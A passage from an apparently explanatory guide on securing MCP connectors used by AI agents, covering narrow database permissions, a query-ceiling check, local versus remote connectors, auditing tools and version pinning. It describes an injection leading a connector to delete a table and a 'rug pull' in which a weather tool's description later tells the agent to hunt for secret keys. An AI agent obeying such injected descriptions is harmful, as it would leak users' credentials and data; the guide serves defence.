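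These figures reflect the access specified in the instructions, and a careful administrator may grant less. The comparison also leaves out queries generated at run time. Some connectors let the model write any query, so they may have more use for broad access than their code suggests, but broad access is also riskier in those connectors.

A separate database account with narrow permissions for each connector is the best fix. Where several connectors already share an account, MAP can limit them separately. An administrator gives each connector's process a ceiling, and MAP checks every outgoing query from outside that process:

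allow(process, query) if class(query) ≤ ceiling(process), where read < write < administer

If an injection leads a read-only connector to try to delete a table, MAP blocks the query even though the account's permissions would allow it. The check added 28 microseconds to the average query and cut queries per second by 13.6%. MAP can't determine which rows a connector may read, so Ana's row policy is still necessary. It is also designed for a connector and database that run on the same machine.

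A connector's access tends to grow over time. *MCP-38* notes that new features lead connectors to request more permissions, and that developers don't remove permissions when they drop the features that needed them. A company should review a connector's permissions at each update, as it would for an employee who changes roles.

### Local and remote connectors

A local connector runs on the user's computer or the company's server, and a remote one runs on somebody else's. They need different protection:

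| | Local connector | Remote connector |
|---|---|---|
| What it can reach without a sandbox | Everything the user's account can reach | What the application sends it, and any service that its credentials open |
| Can the company inspect the code? | Usually | Rarely |
| Can the company keep using one version? | Yes | No, because the operator can replace it at any time |
| Best way to limit it | A container with few files and network addresses | Sending less data and granting narrower credentials |

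Reviewers can inspect a local connector without reading all its code. The toolkit in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) searches the code of Python connectors for risky functions, and can also run a connector in a container and record what it does. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) tests whether a connector will return files it shouldn't. The method finds functions that might do so, runs the connector with test files in place, and checks whether the files' contents appear in a reply.

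Such tests are valid only for the version tested, so the company should pin the connector and the other packages it uses. Pinning means recording the exact versions and installing nothing newer until somebody has checked the update. This also delays security fixes, so somebody has to follow the announcements. Pinning is still necessary when the connector runs in a container. AgentBound's container, for example, downloads the connector's package before it closes the network, so the download could contain new code if the connector isn't pinned.

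A company can't pin a remote connector to a fixed version. Bühler and colleagues describe "rug pull" attacks, in which a connector works as expected until users trust it and then changes its description. In their example, a weather tool's description changes after the third call to tell the agent to look for secret keys. The application can detect this change by saving the description the company approved and refusing to continue if it differs. It can't detect a change to the connector's code if the description stays the same. MCP's authorization tokens don't help with this, because they control who may use a connector and don't show what code it runs.

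Remote connectors also come and go quickly. *Exposed by Design* (2026) scanned the internet for MCP connectors in July. One scan found 464, of which 193 (41.6%) were missing from the next scan three days later. Some may have been temporarily offline, but a yearly security review can't keep up with changes that fast.

Remote connectors do have one advantage, since they can't read the company's files unless something sends them. A remote connector is a sensible choice when its operator already has the data. The delivery company already knows where the parcel is, so the support company risks little by using the delivery company's tracker, provided that ordinary code sends only the tracking number and accepts only a status and a date. A remote service that summarises tickets is much riskier, because it needs the full text of customers' messages, which the support company can't control after sending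 it.
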